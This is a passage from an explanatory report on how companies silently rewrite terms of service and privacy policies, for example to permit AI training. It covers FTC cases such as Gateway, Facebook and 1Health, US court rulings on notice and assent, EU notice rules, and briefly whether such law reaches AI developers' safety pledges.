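Tracking can also miss changes that apply only in some countries. Many companies publish different terms for different regions, and the generative AI collection at Open Terms Archive covers texts for the European Union and China. If a company gave itself new rights over Americans' data alone, the change might not appear in that collection. This could plausibly happen, since LinkedIn excluded EU users when it started using members' data for generative AI.

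A tracker can also follow the main contract but miss the document that matters. The generative AI collection has 55 documents for 19 services, about three each, while King and colleagues found that OpenAI relied on at least six policies for chat data alone. Zoom could widen its rights over customers' content by editing its separate Privacy Statement, and a tracker that followed only the terms of service would miss the change.

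More volunteers could fix many of these coverage problems, but the problem of having too much to read gets worse as coverage improves. If each of the 1,114 documents in the open collections changed four times a year, Open Terms Archive would publish about 12 diffs a day. Many would correct a typing error or update an address. An important edit can also be hidden among dozens of minor ones in a single revision, as the words "for any purpose" were in X's 2024 terms.

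Open Terms Archive lists a tool called Scripta Manent, from the office of the French ambassador for digital affairs, which combines all the changes to a document between two dates, so a reader can check a year of small revisions in one comparison. Language models could also separate trivial edits from the rest at little cost, but they would sometimes make mistakes, and a person would still have to decide which changes deserved publicity.

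Getting an audience for these changes is harder. Open Terms Archive invites people to post interesting ones on social media under the hashtag #TermsSpotting. Its newsletter covers the project and its partners but not changes to terms, so subscribers would not learn from it that a service they use had rewritten its licence. Someone still has to look for the changes, as someone had to open Zoom's terms.

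### Did a tracker have Zoom's change first?

It is unclear whether any tracker had saved Zoom's March text before August 6, 2023. The Markup (2023) and The Record traced the uproar to Stack Diary's article. The Record wrote that Zoom had changed the terms "apparently back in March", which suggests that reporters did not have a dated copy from a tracker. FunnyMonkey and a Diffchecker user made their comparisons in August, after the story broke.

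A tracker could still have saved the text without anyone noticing. The evidence would then have been public for up to 128 days but lacked a reader who understood it and had somewhere to publish, as in Facebook's case in 2007. If no tracker had the text, adding one declaration for Zoom would have fixed the gap in coverage. A saved version dated between March 31 and August 6 would show which happened and help settle when Zoom first posted the new terms.

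## When does the Federal Trade Commission treat a quiet change as unlawful?

Since 2004, the FTC has argued that a company can break American consumer law by quietly changing its terms, even if its contract allows the change. It has made this argument in cases against a seller of reading courses, Facebook and a genetic testing firm. Each company had weakened a privacy promise and applied the weaker version to data it already held. All three settled, so no court ruled on the argument, and none of the cases was about training AI.

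### Deception and unfairness

The FTC brought these cases under Section 5 of the FTC Act, which forbids "unfair or deceptive acts or practices in or affecting commerce". Deception and unfairness are separate charges with separate tests, and the FTC can bring both over the same conduct.

The test for deception comes from a 1983 policy statement, which the FTC (2016) later summarized. A statement, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers and is material, meaning likely to affect what they do or decide about a product. A photo site that promises never to train AI on customers' pictures, and then does, has made a false representation. If the site announces "new controls for your photos" without mentioning that it has started training on them, it may have deceived customers by omission.

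Under the 1983 statement, the FTC can often presume from the nature of a practice that it is material, without separate evidence. This presumption can apply even if a company objects that hardly anyone reads privacy policies, so a promise in one can't have affected anybody's decisions.

Unfairness doesn't require a misleading statement. The FTC set out the modern test in a 1980 letter to two senators, and Congress later wrote it into the Act. According to the text quoted in *Misinterpreting Section 5(n) of the FTC Act* (2024), the FTC can't call a practice unfair unless it meets three conditions:

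- It causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury to consumers.
- Consumers can't reasonably avoid the injury.
- Benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh the injury.

In the 1980 letter, the FTC wrote that substantial injury usually means lost money, and sometimes a risk to health or safety. It would not act on "trivial or merely speculative" harms, or normally on distress alone. But a small harm to many people could count, as could a significant risk of concrete harm. The FTC also accepted that consumers could, in some sense, avoid any injury by hiring experts to test every product, but thought this too expensive to expect of them. It could reject on similar grounds a company's argument that customers should have reread its terms every month.

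### Gateway Learning

Gateway Learning sold "Hooked on Phonics" courses to parents through its website. In its privacy policy, quoted in the FTC's *In the Matter of Gateway Learning Corp., Complaint* (2004), the company said it did not "sell, rent or loan" customers' personal information without their explicit consent. It also promised not to share personal information about children under 13 with anyone. If its practices materially changed, it promised to notify customers on the site or by email and let them opt out.

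In April 2003 Gateway began renting out customers' names, addresses, phone numbers and purchase histories, along with the age range and gender of their children. It did not revise its policy until June 20. The new version said Gateway might give customers' details to "reputable companies", but still contained the old promise about children. Gateway posted it without indicating that anything had changed, and kept renting out data collected under the old policy until about July 1.

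Gateway seems to have been caught because of the rentals rather than the edit. LISNews, a news site for librarians, quotes an account in which a Washington Post reporter saw the customer list advertised in a trade publication at $95 per 1,000 names.

The FTC brought three charges:

1. Gateway deceived customers by promising not to share their information, or their children's, and then sharing it. This covered the rentals from April onwards, before Gateway had edited anything.
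2. Gateway acted unfairly by applying the June policy to information it had collected earlier. This covered only about eleven days of rentals.
3. Gateway deceived customers by promising to notify them of material changes and then merely posting a new policy.

The second charge matters most for silent changes because it did not depend on what Gateway had said about notice. The third was possible only because Gateway had promised notice, and the first would apply to any company that broke a promise.

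In its *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order to Aid Public Comment* (2004), the FTC identified the injury as unwanted mail and telemarketing calls. The harm to each family is modest, but it fits the idea that a small harm to many people can be substantial.

Gateway did not admit breaking the law, but it paid $4,608, all it had earned from the rentals. The FTC's *In the Matter of Gateway Learning Corp., Decision and Order* (2004) barred it from sharing the old data unless customers opted in, and required the same consent before Gateway applied any future material change to data it already held. This was stricter than Gateway's own policy, which had offered only an opt-out. The order was due to last twenty years.

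The FTC described this as its first case over a material change to a privacy policy. Howard Beales, who ran its Bureau of Consumer Protection, summarised the principle as "You can change the rules but not after the game has been played."

The FTC was more careful when the payment company Visa asked it to confirm that financial firms, which had their own privacy law, could still rely on an opt-out after the order. The FTC (2004) replied that the order did not interpret that law, and that requiring opt-in consent was "appropriate under these circumstances". It seems to have treated the requirement as a remedy for one company rather than a rule for all of them.

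### Facebook's privacy changes of 2009

Unlike Gateway, which had told its customers nothing, Facebook required every user to click through a notice, but the FTC still thought the company had broken the law.

On November 19, 2009, Facebook changed its privacy policy to make some information "publicly available", including users' names, profile pictures and lists of friends. It began applying the change around December 8, overriding the settings of people who had restricted access to that information. According to the FTC's *In the Matter of Facebook, Inc., Complaint* (2012), about 586,000 users had blocked their friends' apps from seeing any of their profile information. Those blocks no longer covered the information Facebook had made public.

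Facebook introduced the change through a "Privacy Wizard", a series of pages where it promised users "more control" and let them keep their "Old Settings" for ten types of information. It did not adequately explain that the old settings would no longer protect the newly public information. A user who had shared their list of friends with "Only Friends" could keep every old setting and still have that list made public.

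Privacy groups complained to the FTC on December 17, about nine days after the change began, according to EPIC's *FTC Facebook Settlement*. The FTC announced a settlement almost two years later.

Two of the FTC's eight counts concerned the December change. In one, the FTC alleged that Facebook had deceived users by promising them control while leaving out a fact they would have cared about. In the other, it alleged that Facebook had acted unfairly by applying the change, without users' informed consent, to information it already held. The change could do much more harm than junk mail, because a list of friends could reveal someone's sexual orientation or political views to an employer, and unwelcome contacts might work out where someone lived.

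A re-acceptance prompt therefore doesn't protect a company if it hides the important part of the change. Each Facebook user clicked to accept, but users can't give informed consent to something the notice doesn't explain.

The FTC made its order against Facebook final in July 2012. The FTC's *Facebook, Inc.; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2011) explains the main terms. Facebook had to give clear and prominent notice and get users' express consent before materially exceeding their privacy settings when sharing information it already held. It also had to hire independent assessors to check its privacy programme every two years for twenty years.

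The order did not require Facebook to pay anything, but the FTC warned that each later violation could bring a penalty of up to $16,000. The government eventually accused Facebook of breaking the order. The passage of the Justice Department's complaint that compares the two cases is about Facebook's sharing of data with apps used by people's friends, not the 2009 policy change. That data sharing had been the first count in the original case.

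### 1Health and the sharing that had not happened

The genetic testing firm 1Health, called Vitagene until October 2020, sold DNA test kits and health reports. It displayed padlocks on its website and told customers there that their health information was "yours, and yours only". Until April 2020 its privacy policy allowed it to share personal information only for narrow purposes, such as having a laboratory analyse a sample.

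The policy also contained a typical modification clause, which the FTC's *In the Matter of 1Health.io Inc., Complaint* quotes. The clause let 1Health change the policy at any time and give notice of material changes just by posting the new version, and it counted continued use as agreement.

In April and December 2020, 1Health posted new policies that let it share customers' information with supermarket chains, pharmacies, supplement makers and other businesses so that those businesses could promote their products. The policies also applied to people who had bought a kit before April 2020, but the company did nothing to notify them beyond posting the text.

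1Health had promised only to post the text, so the FTC could not easily repeat its third charge against Gateway. It charged 1Health with unfairness instead, which suggests that following a modification clause is no defence under Section 5 for a company that changes its terms silently.

The FTC also went further than it had before by challenging the new policies while acknowledging that 1Health had "not yet implemented" the wider sharing. No supermarket had received anyone's genetic data under those policies. The FTC argued that 1Health could start at any time without further notice, and that unauthorised access to such data could lead to discrimination or damage people's finances or reputations.

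The law firm Wilson Sonsini's *FTC Announces Proposed Settlement with 1Health.io Genetic Testing Firm* (2023) objected that the FTC had never explained how the policy change caused, or was likely to cause, substantial injury. The FTC had only listed harms that might follow if someone disclosed the data. The objection is fair, given what the FTC wrote about speculative harms in 1980. The FTC's best reply is that a significant risk of concrete harm is enough, and that a company creates such a risk when it gives itself permission to share people's DNA results. A court could have ruled for either side, but 1Health settled without admitting or denying the allegations.

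The FTC's *In the Matter of 1Health.io Inc., Agreement Containing Consent Order* bars 1Health from sharing health information with third parties until it has told customers what it will share, with whom and why, and they have agreed. The explanation has to be separate from any privacy policy or terms of service, and closing a notice doesn't count as agreement.

1Health also paid $75,000 for refunds, which probably had little to do with the new privacy policies. In its complaint, the FTC also accused 1Health of leaving health reports on at least 2,383 people exposed online, and the order defines a group of customers by that exposure. The FTC (2024) sent refunds to more than 2,400 people, close to the number whose reports were allegedly exposed.

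### The rule on data already collected

| | Gateway Learning | Facebook | 1Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTC order made final | 2004 | 2012 | 2023 |
| Earlier promise | No renting of personal data without consent | Users could restrict who saw their information | Sharing only for narrow purposes |
| How the company told users | Posted the new policy | Click-through notice that left out the main point | Posted the new policies |
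| Had the company acted on the change? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Payment | $4,608 | None | $75,000, for refunds |

The FTC maintained in all three cases that a company needs people's express consent before it applies materially weaker terms to data it collected under a stronger promise. Samuel Levine, then director of the Bureau of Consumer Protection, presented this as a general prohibition when the FTC announced the 1Health settlement. Gotshall (2004), in *Website Privacy Policies*, had already concluded from Gateway's case that reserving the right to change a policy does not let a website apply the changes to old data.

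Suppose a photo site promised in 2022 to use customers' pictures only to display them, and in 2026 it wants to train AI on them. It can announce the change and train on pictures that customers upload afterwards. To train on earlier pictures, it would need each customer's consent. If it posts new terms and trains on everything, it has done roughly what Gateway did. If it also emails customers about new features without mentioning the training, it has repeated Facebook's mistake as well.

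The rule is less firmly established than Levine's statement suggests. An FTC complaint sets out what the agency has reason to believe, and a settlement binds only the company that signs it. Other companies follow the settlement terms because they want to avoid a case of their own.

The rule also applies only if the company had promised to limit its use of customers' data, so the exact wording of old terms matters a great deal. All three cases involved personal information. It is uncertain whether the FTC would treat a wider licence over a seller's photo of a handmade vase in the same way, because the photo may reveal nothing about the seller.

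AI training might also be easier to defend than renting out a mailing list. In each complaint, the FTC simply asserted that no benefit outweighed the injury. A company that trained a fraud detector on old messages could point to a benefit for its customers, and the FTC would have to explain why that benefit didn't outweigh the injury.

### The warning of February 2024

The FTC applied the rule to AI in a blog post of February 13, 2024, which warned companies not to resolve their conflict of interest over user data by rewriting their promises. The warning covers a company that adopts "more permissive data practices", such as starting to use consumers' data for AI training, and informs consumers only through an amendment to its terms or privacy policy that is both "surreptitious" and "retroactive". Even then, the FTC said only that the practice "may be" unfair or deceptive.

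The post did not define "surreptitious", but it cited Gateway and 1Health as examples, and both had published their new policies on their websites. A change can therefore be surreptitious even if anyone could have found it. Changes announced in advance are different. Authors feared that new terms for the audiobook platform Findaway Voices by Spotify would allow AI training on their narration, but according to VentureBeat, the platform had published those terms in the same week as the post, a month before they would take effect.

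Further down, the FTC wrote more strongly that a business which collects data under one set of privacy commitments "cannot then unilaterally renege" on them. This sentence has no "may" and doesn't mention secrecy. Unlike the first sentence, it would cover a company that prominently announces a retroactive change but gives users no way to refuse it, if the change broke an earlier commitment. The three orders support this stricter reading, since they require consent and not just notice.

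The blog post made no new law, because it can't add to the duties already in Section 5. *Again, AI Does Not Change The Law* (2024), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, described the post as a restatement of existing guidance.

Some coverage made the FTC's warning sound firmer than it was. The FTC said that quietly changing terms "may be" unlawful, while The Record ran the headline *FTC says it will go after companies that ‘quietly’ change privacy policies*. The headline had some basis, because the FTC also said it would "continue to bring actions" against companies that secretly rewrote their terms, but the agency had not committed to a case against any particular company.

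### Was the warning late or unnecessary?

VentureBeat called the FTC's warning "late in coming". Zoom had changed its terms and backed down six months earlier, and Google had updated its privacy policy the previous July. The FTC had also heard about the problem at its roundtable in October 2023, where Bradley Kuhn of the Software Freedom Conservancy, a non-profit that supports free software, warned that people might already have agreed to let companies train on their creative work.

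The FTC has a good answer to the charge that companies lacked warning. It can say that they had known the rule for almost twenty years, and that it had repeated the rule in the 1Health case two months before the Zoom story broke. In May 2023 it had also settled cases with Amazon and its doorbell-camera company Ring that dealt partly with what they told users about training on their data. These points are a weaker answer to the charge that the FTC was slow to enforce the rule against AI training, since neither of the precedents in the blog post involved AI.

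The other criticism is that many updates only spell out rights a company already has. Katie Gardner, the lawyer who made this point about Zoom, also noted that some privacy laws, including California's, require companies to update their privacy policies every year. Frequent revisions alone are therefore not suspicious.

Gardner's argument works well against a charge of unfair retroactive change. If the old terms already allowed AI training, the company has not weakened anything. Adobe could make this argument about its February 2024 update, because the sentence on machine learning that alarmed users had been in its terms for years.

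But that argument doesn't rule out deception, which depends on how reasonable consumers would have understood the terms, even if a lawyer could read them more broadly. If customers took "improve our services" to mean fixing bugs, a later clarification that it includes training an image generator might suggest that the old wording was misleading. The problem would then be the earlier terms rather than the update. The FTC would still have to show that the misunderstanding was reasonable, which would be hard with such a vague phrase.

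### What the FTC has done since

Andrew Ferguson replaced Lina Khan as FTC chairman in 2025. According to Perkins Coie's *Privacy Law Recap 2025*, the agency's leaders said they had moved away from novel theories under Section 5 and towards more established ones under laws such as the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act.

The rule against retroactive changes dates back to at least 2004, when the FTC unanimously accepted the Gateway settlement during George W. Bush's presidency. The 1Health case, in which the FTC sued over a policy the company had not yet acted on, is closer to what the agency's new leaders say they want to avoid.

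Ferguson endorsed at least part of the older position in March 2025, after the genetic testing company 23andMe filed for bankruptcy. In a letter to the official overseeing the case, he wrote that any buyer should agree to follow 23andMe's privacy policies, "including as to any changes it subsequently makes". According to CFO Dive, he also wrote that such promises "must be kept". Frankfurt Kurnit's *Genetic Promises Under the Microscope* connected the letter to the FTC's earlier settlements over genetic privacy, including 1Health's. The 1Health order similarly requires any buyer to honour the policy in force when the company collected the data and to get consent before materially changing it.

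Ferguson's letter is good evidence of continuity, but it concerned a bankruptcy sale and was not an enforcement action. Ferguson relied on the Bankruptcy Code, and 23andMe had promised that its policies would bind a buyer.

The FTC has continued to sue companies over privacy promises. Crowell & Moring's *FTC Updates (March 23-April 3, 2026)* (2026) reports a complaint accusing the dating app OkCupid of deceiving users about data sharing. The *Wiley Consumer Protection Download* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the FTC, California and Utah sued a telehealth provider for allegedly misrepresenting its privacy policy and sharing patients' health information with advertising platforms. Both cases resemble the first charge against Gateway, that it said one thing and did another, but they don't show how the current FTC would handle a company that rewrote its promise first.

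Ferguson has also treated terms of service as promises in matters other than privacy. In spring 2026 he warned PayPal, Stripe, Visa and Mastercard that denying customers service over their political or religious views could violate the FTC Act if it was inconsistent with the companies' terms or customers' reasonable expectations. A company could respond by rewriting its terms, which would raise the same problem as before.

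The FTC's priorities have changed, though. Coyer (2026), in *FTC to Avoid AI Regs, Focus on Kids Privacy, Sparing Rulemaking*, quotes FTC official Christopher Mufarrige as saying that children's privacy would "play a big role" in enforcement over the coming year. The FTC has also reopened and set aside its final order against Rytr, an AI writing assistant it had accused of helping people produce fake reviews. Mondaq's *The FTC Enters New Chapter in Its Approach to Artificial Intelligence* found only one or two similar reversals in the past two decades. The reversal suggests that the agency is now more reluctant to pursue AI companies on ambitious legal theories, although Rytr's case was not about changed terms.

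The FTC also had fewer commissioners to make these decisions. Five had voted on the Gateway settlement, but three seats were vacant in February 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *FTC Updates (February 9-13, 23-27, 2026)* (2026).

### Does the 2024 warning still stand?

The FTC's website still carried the warning on May 30, 2026, more than a year after the change of leadership and after two rounds of removals. In March 2025 the FTC deleted more than 300 posts, mostly from Khan's time as chair, according to Gizmodo's *FTC Disappears Lina Khan's Thoughts on AI*. Later that year it removed more posts about AI. Common Dreams reports that staff in the Office of Technology, which also worked on the warning, had helped write one of them.

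The warning may have survived because the FTC chose to keep it or because the FTC overlooked it. The March removals affected the agency's business guidance blog, while the warning appeared on its Technology Blog. Gizmodo asked the agency about the removals during a government shutdown and received only an automatic reply.

Deleting the post would not change the law either, since Section 5 and the 1Health order would still apply. But it would remove the FTC's plainest statement that companies could break the law by quietly rewriting their terms to train AI on old data, and companies might reasonably take the removal as a sign that the agency was less likely to sue.

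## Do changed terms bind users who were never told?

Users can argue in court, without waiting for the FTC to act, that a change they never heard about never became part of their contract. American courts have mostly accepted this argument when a company only posted the new text, but they disagree about how much more a company has to do. Several European Union (EU) laws require notice, but they protect different groups of people, and the EU may soon repeal the one that most clearly voids unannounced changes.

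### Why a change needs notice and assent

American courts treat a revised contract as an offer, which has no effect until the other side accepts it. Users can accept through their conduct, but only if they know, or have reason to know, that the company will take it as agreement. Opening an app after the terms have changed is therefore not evidence of acceptance unless the user had some warning of the change.

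The leading case is *Douglas v. US District Court*, decided in 2007 by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states. Joe Douglas had signed up with America Online for long-distance telephone service. Talk America then bought the business and posted a revised contract on its website. The revised contract added charges, required customers to take disputes to private arbitration and barred them from suing as a group. Douglas used the service for another four years without knowing about the changes, according to the law firm Fenwick (2007).

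When Douglas found out about the charges and sued, a trial court sent the case to arbitration under the revised contract. The Ninth Circuit overruled that decision. According to *Ninth Circuit Strikes Down Contract Amendments Unilaterally Posted to Website* (Kim, 2007), no federal appeals court had previously considered whether posting a revised contract online was enough to change its terms. The court held that Douglas could not have accepted an offer without knowing it existed. Talk America assumed that customers would see the contract when they visited the website to pay their bills, but it charged Douglas's credit card automatically, so he had no reason to go there. The court added that customers who did check would have to compare every word of the posted contract with their own copy.

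*Douglas* left open whether a modification clause would have changed the result. Fenwick pointed out that the courts never saw the original contract, so nobody knew whether it contained one. A company with such a clause could argue that its customers had agreed to later changes in advance, and nearly all of the sign-up contracts in Becher and Benoliel's study had one.

### Can users agree in advance to changes they haven't seen?

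*Rodman v. Safeway Inc* (2015), a case in the Northern District of California about grocery prices, tested that argument. Customers of the supermarket chain Safeway had to accept its terms before they could order online. The court found that those terms promised the same prices online as in the shop. But in April 2010 Safeway began adding 10 cents to the online price of items that cost less than a dollar, 20 cents to items between $1 and $1.99, and larger amounts to more expensive items.

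Michael Rodman sued Safeway, and on November 1, 2011, the court refused to dismiss the case. Two weeks later, Safeway changed its terms to state that online and store prices might differ, but it did not tell existing customers. Safeway argued that it didn't have to, because customers had agreed when they registered that it could amend the terms "with or without notice".

The court rejected this argument because "consumers cannot assent to terms that do not yet exist". It also thought Safeway's approach was lopsided. Customers would have to reread the contract before every order, while Safeway knew when it had changed the terms and could easily have told them.

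Safeway sent an email about prices in August 2012, but the court held that this was not adequate notice either. The email didn't mention the terms, and Safeway sent it only to people who had opened one of its emails in the previous six months. Safeway also wrote that prices "may differ", although it always charged more online. The customers therefore kept their old contract, and the Ninth Circuit upheld a judgment of nearly $42 million in *Rodman v. Safeway, Inc* (2017). That decision is not binding precedent, but it ruled against the standard modification clause on the point that *Douglas* left open.

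A Texas court went further and ruled against a company because of a broad modification clause that the company hadn't used. Blockbuster, a film rental company, had been sending records of customers' online rentals to Facebook, which showed them to the customers' friends. Cathryn Harris and others sued under a video privacy law that provides $2,500 for each violation, and Blockbuster tried to move the case to arbitration. The court refused because Blockbuster's terms let it change anything at any time, including the arbitration clause, with immediate effect.

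In *Harris v. Blockbuster Inc.* (2009), the federal court for the Northern District of Texas called Blockbuster's arbitration clause "illusory", meaning that it didn't really commit the company to anything. If Blockbuster expected to lose in arbitration, it could delete the clause, apply the deletion to the dispute already under way and go to court instead, while its customers had no such choice. It didn't matter to the court that Blockbuster had never tried this.

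Companies can easily get around *Harris*. The court contrasted Blockbuster's clause with one that the Texas Supreme Court had upheld for Halliburton, an oil services company. Halliburton could not apply an amendment to a dispute it already knew about, and had to give ten days' notice before ending the arbitration agreement. A company can put similar limits on its arbitration clause and still reserve the right to rewrite the rest of its terms. The opinion also cites a 2007 Texas Supreme Court decision that left this kind of objection to the arbitrator, so another judge might not have considered it.

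### Is an email enough?

Most large companies now send an email when they change their terms, and recent cases are mainly about whether that is enough.

A company must at least prove what it sent. In the Ninth Circuit's *Jackson v. Amazon.com, Inc.* (2023), a delivery driver accused Amazon of spying on drivers' private Facebook groups. Amazon relied on terms it said it had emailed to drivers in 2019, but produced neither the email nor a description of its contents. It also pointed to a clause in the 2016 terms that made drivers responsible for checking for changes. The court said this "stands the law's notice requirement on its head". All three judges agreed that the 2016 terms still applied, and the decision is binding precedent.

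Tile, which makes small trackers for things like keys, had much better records. Melissa Broad and a woman suing as Jane Doe alleged that stalkers had used Tile's trackers to follow them. In October 2023 Tile had emailed all its account holders under the heading "Updated Terms of Service and Privacy Policy". The email linked to the new terms and warned that anyone who used the app from November 26 would be agreeing to them. Broad searched for the email in January 2024 and found it in her spam folder. Doe never knew Tile had sent it. Both women later opened the app. Doe did so to look for the tracker she believed her stalker was using.

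In March 2026, the Ninth Circuit held in *Ireland-Gordy v. Tile, Inc* that both women had accepted the new terms. The court asked whether a reasonably careful user would have had reason to look at them, given the relationship between the two sides, the design of the email and any other notices. The first two factors favoured Tile, because people who register an email address should expect updates there and the email was clear. The third counted against Tile, because it could have shown a pop-up the next time someone opened the app. The court stressed that a mass email would not be enough in every case.

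Two parts of the decision are worrying for users. Tile didn't mention in its email that the arbitration terms had changed, and the court said it didn't have to list every revision. By the same reasoning, a company might be able to add an AI training clause by emailing users about "updated terms" without mentioning AI. Tile had also promised in its earlier terms not to enforce material changes to the arbitration section unless users "expressly agree" to them. The court decided that opening the app after the email was express agreement, which is a very loose reading of "expressly" for someone who had never seen the email.

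Five months later, different Ninth Circuit judges reached the opposite result in *Rickes v. Thermo Fisher Scientific, Inc.* (2026). Thermo Fisher, a maker of scientific equipment, had emailed an arbitration agreement to its employees and given them 45 days to opt out. It could show that it had sent Scott Rickes four emails, but not that he had opened any of them. The court held that Rickes hadn't accepted the agreement by continuing to work.

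The two decisions can perhaps be reconciled, because Tile's users opened its app after Tile had sent them a warning that doing so would count as agreement, whereas Rickes simply kept the job he already had. But Doe knew no more about Tile's warning than Rickes knew about his employer's emails. Neither decision is binding precedent, so a user who ignores companies' emails can't be sure which one a judge would follow.

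Notices on a screen can fail too. Fenwick's *Ninth Circuit Reinforces Stricter Standards for Online User Agreements* describes two decisions from early 2025, against the fitness-booking service ClassPass and the advice site JustAnswer. Both companies had linked to their terms on a sign-in page, and the Ninth Circuit refused to enforce those terms. One judge in the JustAnswer case urged the court to find a "more sensical" approach. The Ninth Circuit (2026) ruled in August partly for and partly against SimpliSafe, a home security company, in a dispute over whether online customers had accepted its terms. All three cases were about terms presented when people first signed up or bought something, but the court in Tile's case applied much the same test to a change in terms.

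A re-acceptance prompt like Adobe's is much safer for a company because users have to click on it, but contract law doesn't require the prompt to explain the changes well.

### Why so few users get a ruling

None of these cases was about AI training. Most were about arbitration, partly because companies usually cite their new terms to get a case out of court, so judges have to decide whether the terms apply before they reach the complaint.

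An arbitrator is a private decision-maker who takes the place of a judge. Arbitration clauses often bar class actions as well, so each customer has to bring a separate claim. Safeway's markup would have added $12 to an order of 40 items at $2.50 each, far too little to justify hiring a lawyer. A class action combined many such losses into a judgment of nearly $42 million. If an enforceable clause had required individual arbitration, most of those customers would probably have recovered nothing.

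Companies can have the arbitrator decide whether a dispute belongs in arbitration. Tile's October 2023 terms did this, so once the court found that those terms applied, it sent everything else to the arbitrator.

An AI training clause is even harder to challenge on this basis. Safeway's customers could use their receipts to calculate their losses, but a photographer would struggle to prove what one picture added to a model trained on millions.

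### What European law requires

EU law depends less on whether a user agreed. Its main rules on changed terms are in two directives, which work through each country's own legislation, and two regulations, which apply directly.

| Law | Whom it protects | What it requires | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfair terms directive (93/13) | Consumers | Standard terms must be fair. A clause is suspect if it lets a company change the contract without a valid reason stated in it | An unfair clause doesn't bind the consumer |
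| Digital content directive (2019/770), Article 19 | Consumers who pay with money or, in most cases, personal data | The contract must allow changes to an ongoing service and give a valid reason. The company must explain them clearly and charge nothing extra | Consumers get at least 30 days to leave if a change harms their use of the service more than slightly |
| Platform-to-business regulation (2019/1150), Article 3 | Businesses that sell to consumers through an online platform | At least 15 days' notice of changed terms, by email or another lasting medium | A change made without the required notice is void |
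| Digital Services Act (2022/2065), Article 14 | Anyone using an online intermediary, such as a social network or hosting service | The provider must tell users about any significant change to its terms | Regulators can impose fines, and users can claim compensation for losses |

The unfair terms directive lets a consumer challenge the modification clause itself. A European court can therefore consider whether the company could fairly give itself such a broad power, while an American court asks whether the user had notice of a particular change. The directive still leaves room for changes to open-ended contracts if the company gives reasonable notice and the consumer is free to leave.

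Article 19 of the digital content directive has limited relevance to AI training because it covers changes to the service. A photo site that starts training on customers' pictures may look and work exactly as before, so the company could argue that it hadn't changed the service.

The platform-to-business regulation is stricter, but it covers far fewer people. It protects someone who sells prints through an online marketplace, but not a hobbyist who stores pictures there. Platforms must give at least fifteen days' notice, and longer if businesses need time to adapt. Sellers can accidentally waive the rest of the notice period, since listing a new product during it normally counts as a waiver. Article 8 bans retroactive changes unless the law requires them or they benefit the businesses concerned.

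The Digital Services Act covers almost everyone but requires less. It sets no minimum notice period, doesn't make an unannounced change void, and doesn't define a "significant" change. Its preamble gives as examples new rules on what users may post and other changes that could directly affect their ability to use the service. The text leaves room for a company to argue that an AI training clause does neither, though that argument would be weak when users have closed their accounts over such clauses.

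### The proposed repeal

The Digital Omnibus, a proposal to simplify the EU's digital laws, would repeal the platform-to-business regulation, according to the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*. *Proposal for a Regulation amending Regulations (EU) 2016/1679* (2026), a June note from the Council of the EU, still lists the regulation for repeal in its full title. That title doesn't list the other three laws in the table among those the proposal would change.

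Göhsl (2026) objects in *The EU May Repeal P2B Regulation as Part of Its Digital Omnibus* that legislators would have to renegotiate the Digital Markets Act before repealing the P2B Regulation, because the act depends on the regulation's definitions. Member states agreed their position on the wider Digital Omnibus proposal on October 21 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). They still had to negotiate with the European Parliament (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*), so the regulation remained in force at that point.

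Rudl reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) that the member states also want to make it easier to train AI on personal data. If both changes pass, European sellers would lose their guaranteed notice period, and companies could use personal data for training more freely.

### One silent change under both systems

Suppose a photo site's terms let it copy users' pictures "to operate the service" and include the usual clause allowing it to change the terms. In March, without telling anyone, it adds a right to train AI on "all content, whenever uploaded". In April it trains an image generator on every picture it holds. Two hobbyists, one in California and one in France, have been uploading family photos since 2015 and keep using the site.

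**In California**, the new clause probably doesn't bind the photographer. Under *Douglas*, it is an offer she never knew about, so her visits in March and April don't count as acceptance. Under the reasoning in *Rodman*, the modification clause doesn't help the site. The old licence still applies, and training an image generator is hard to describe as operating a photo site.

She could therefore claim that the site broke the contract. She could also claim that it infringed her copyright by copying the photos for a purpose she hadn't licensed, though the site would probably answer that training is fair use. But if the terms she accepted in 2015 contained an arbitration clause, that clause would remain in force even if she showed that the new terms didn't bind her. She would probably have to bring her claim alone, for a loss she can't easily measure. A Texas court following *Harris* might let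 her avoid arbitration, because the site could have rewritten the clause at any time. The FTC could also treat the retroactive change as unfair, but she couldn't make it act.

If the site had emailed her about "updated terms" in March, her case would be much weaker. Under the reasoning in Tile's case, she might have accepted the training clause by opening the site, even if the email had gone to spam.

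**In France**, the photographer would first challenge the modification clause. It lets the site change its terms for any reason and without notice, so a court would probably find it unfair. The new training clause would then have no basis in the contract, and the old licence would continue. The site has probably also broken the Digital Services Act by not telling users about the change, so the photographer could complain to the national regulator.

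EU copyright law lets companies copy works they can lawfully access for data mining unless the owner has reserved that right, and the site might claim that this covers training AI on the old uploads. But family photos usually contain personal data. The General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, requires a company to tell people before it uses their data for a new purpose, and the site didn't.

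The French photographer also has a better chance of getting help. EU law allows approved consumer organisations to sue on behalf of many people and ask a court to stop the practice and award compensation. If the photographer closes the account, the digital content directive generally requires the site to stop using the photos. An exception covers material that the site has combined with other data and can't separate without disproportionate effort, and the site could argue that this includes photos used to train a model.

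Both photographers are too late to prevent the copying, unlike the media companies in the Oslo case. A court might order the site to delete or retrain the model, though none of these notice rules specifically provides for such an order.

A French business selling prints through a shop on the same site would have the strongest case. The change is void because the site gave no notice, so the business wouldn't need to show that the modification clause was unfair or that the change was significant. The ban on retroactive changes separately protects the pictures uploaded before March. The EU is proposing to repeal both protections.

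## Do the laws on broken promises reach AI safety pledges?

The two photographers had a contract with the site, but most people who depend on an AI developer's safety pledge have no such contract. They therefore can't argue that the old text still binds the developer. Consumer protection law looks more promising because it also covers public statements. It works reasonably well when a developer breaks a pledge that is still on its website, and much less well when it deletes the pledge first. Some newer laws deal directly with safety frameworks, but they mostly don't cover pledges made in blog posts.

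### Whom would a safety pledge mislead?

Suppose a developer says on its website: "We will not release a model until outside experts have tested whether it could help someone build a biological weapon." It later deletes the sentence and releases a model that nobody outside the company has tested.

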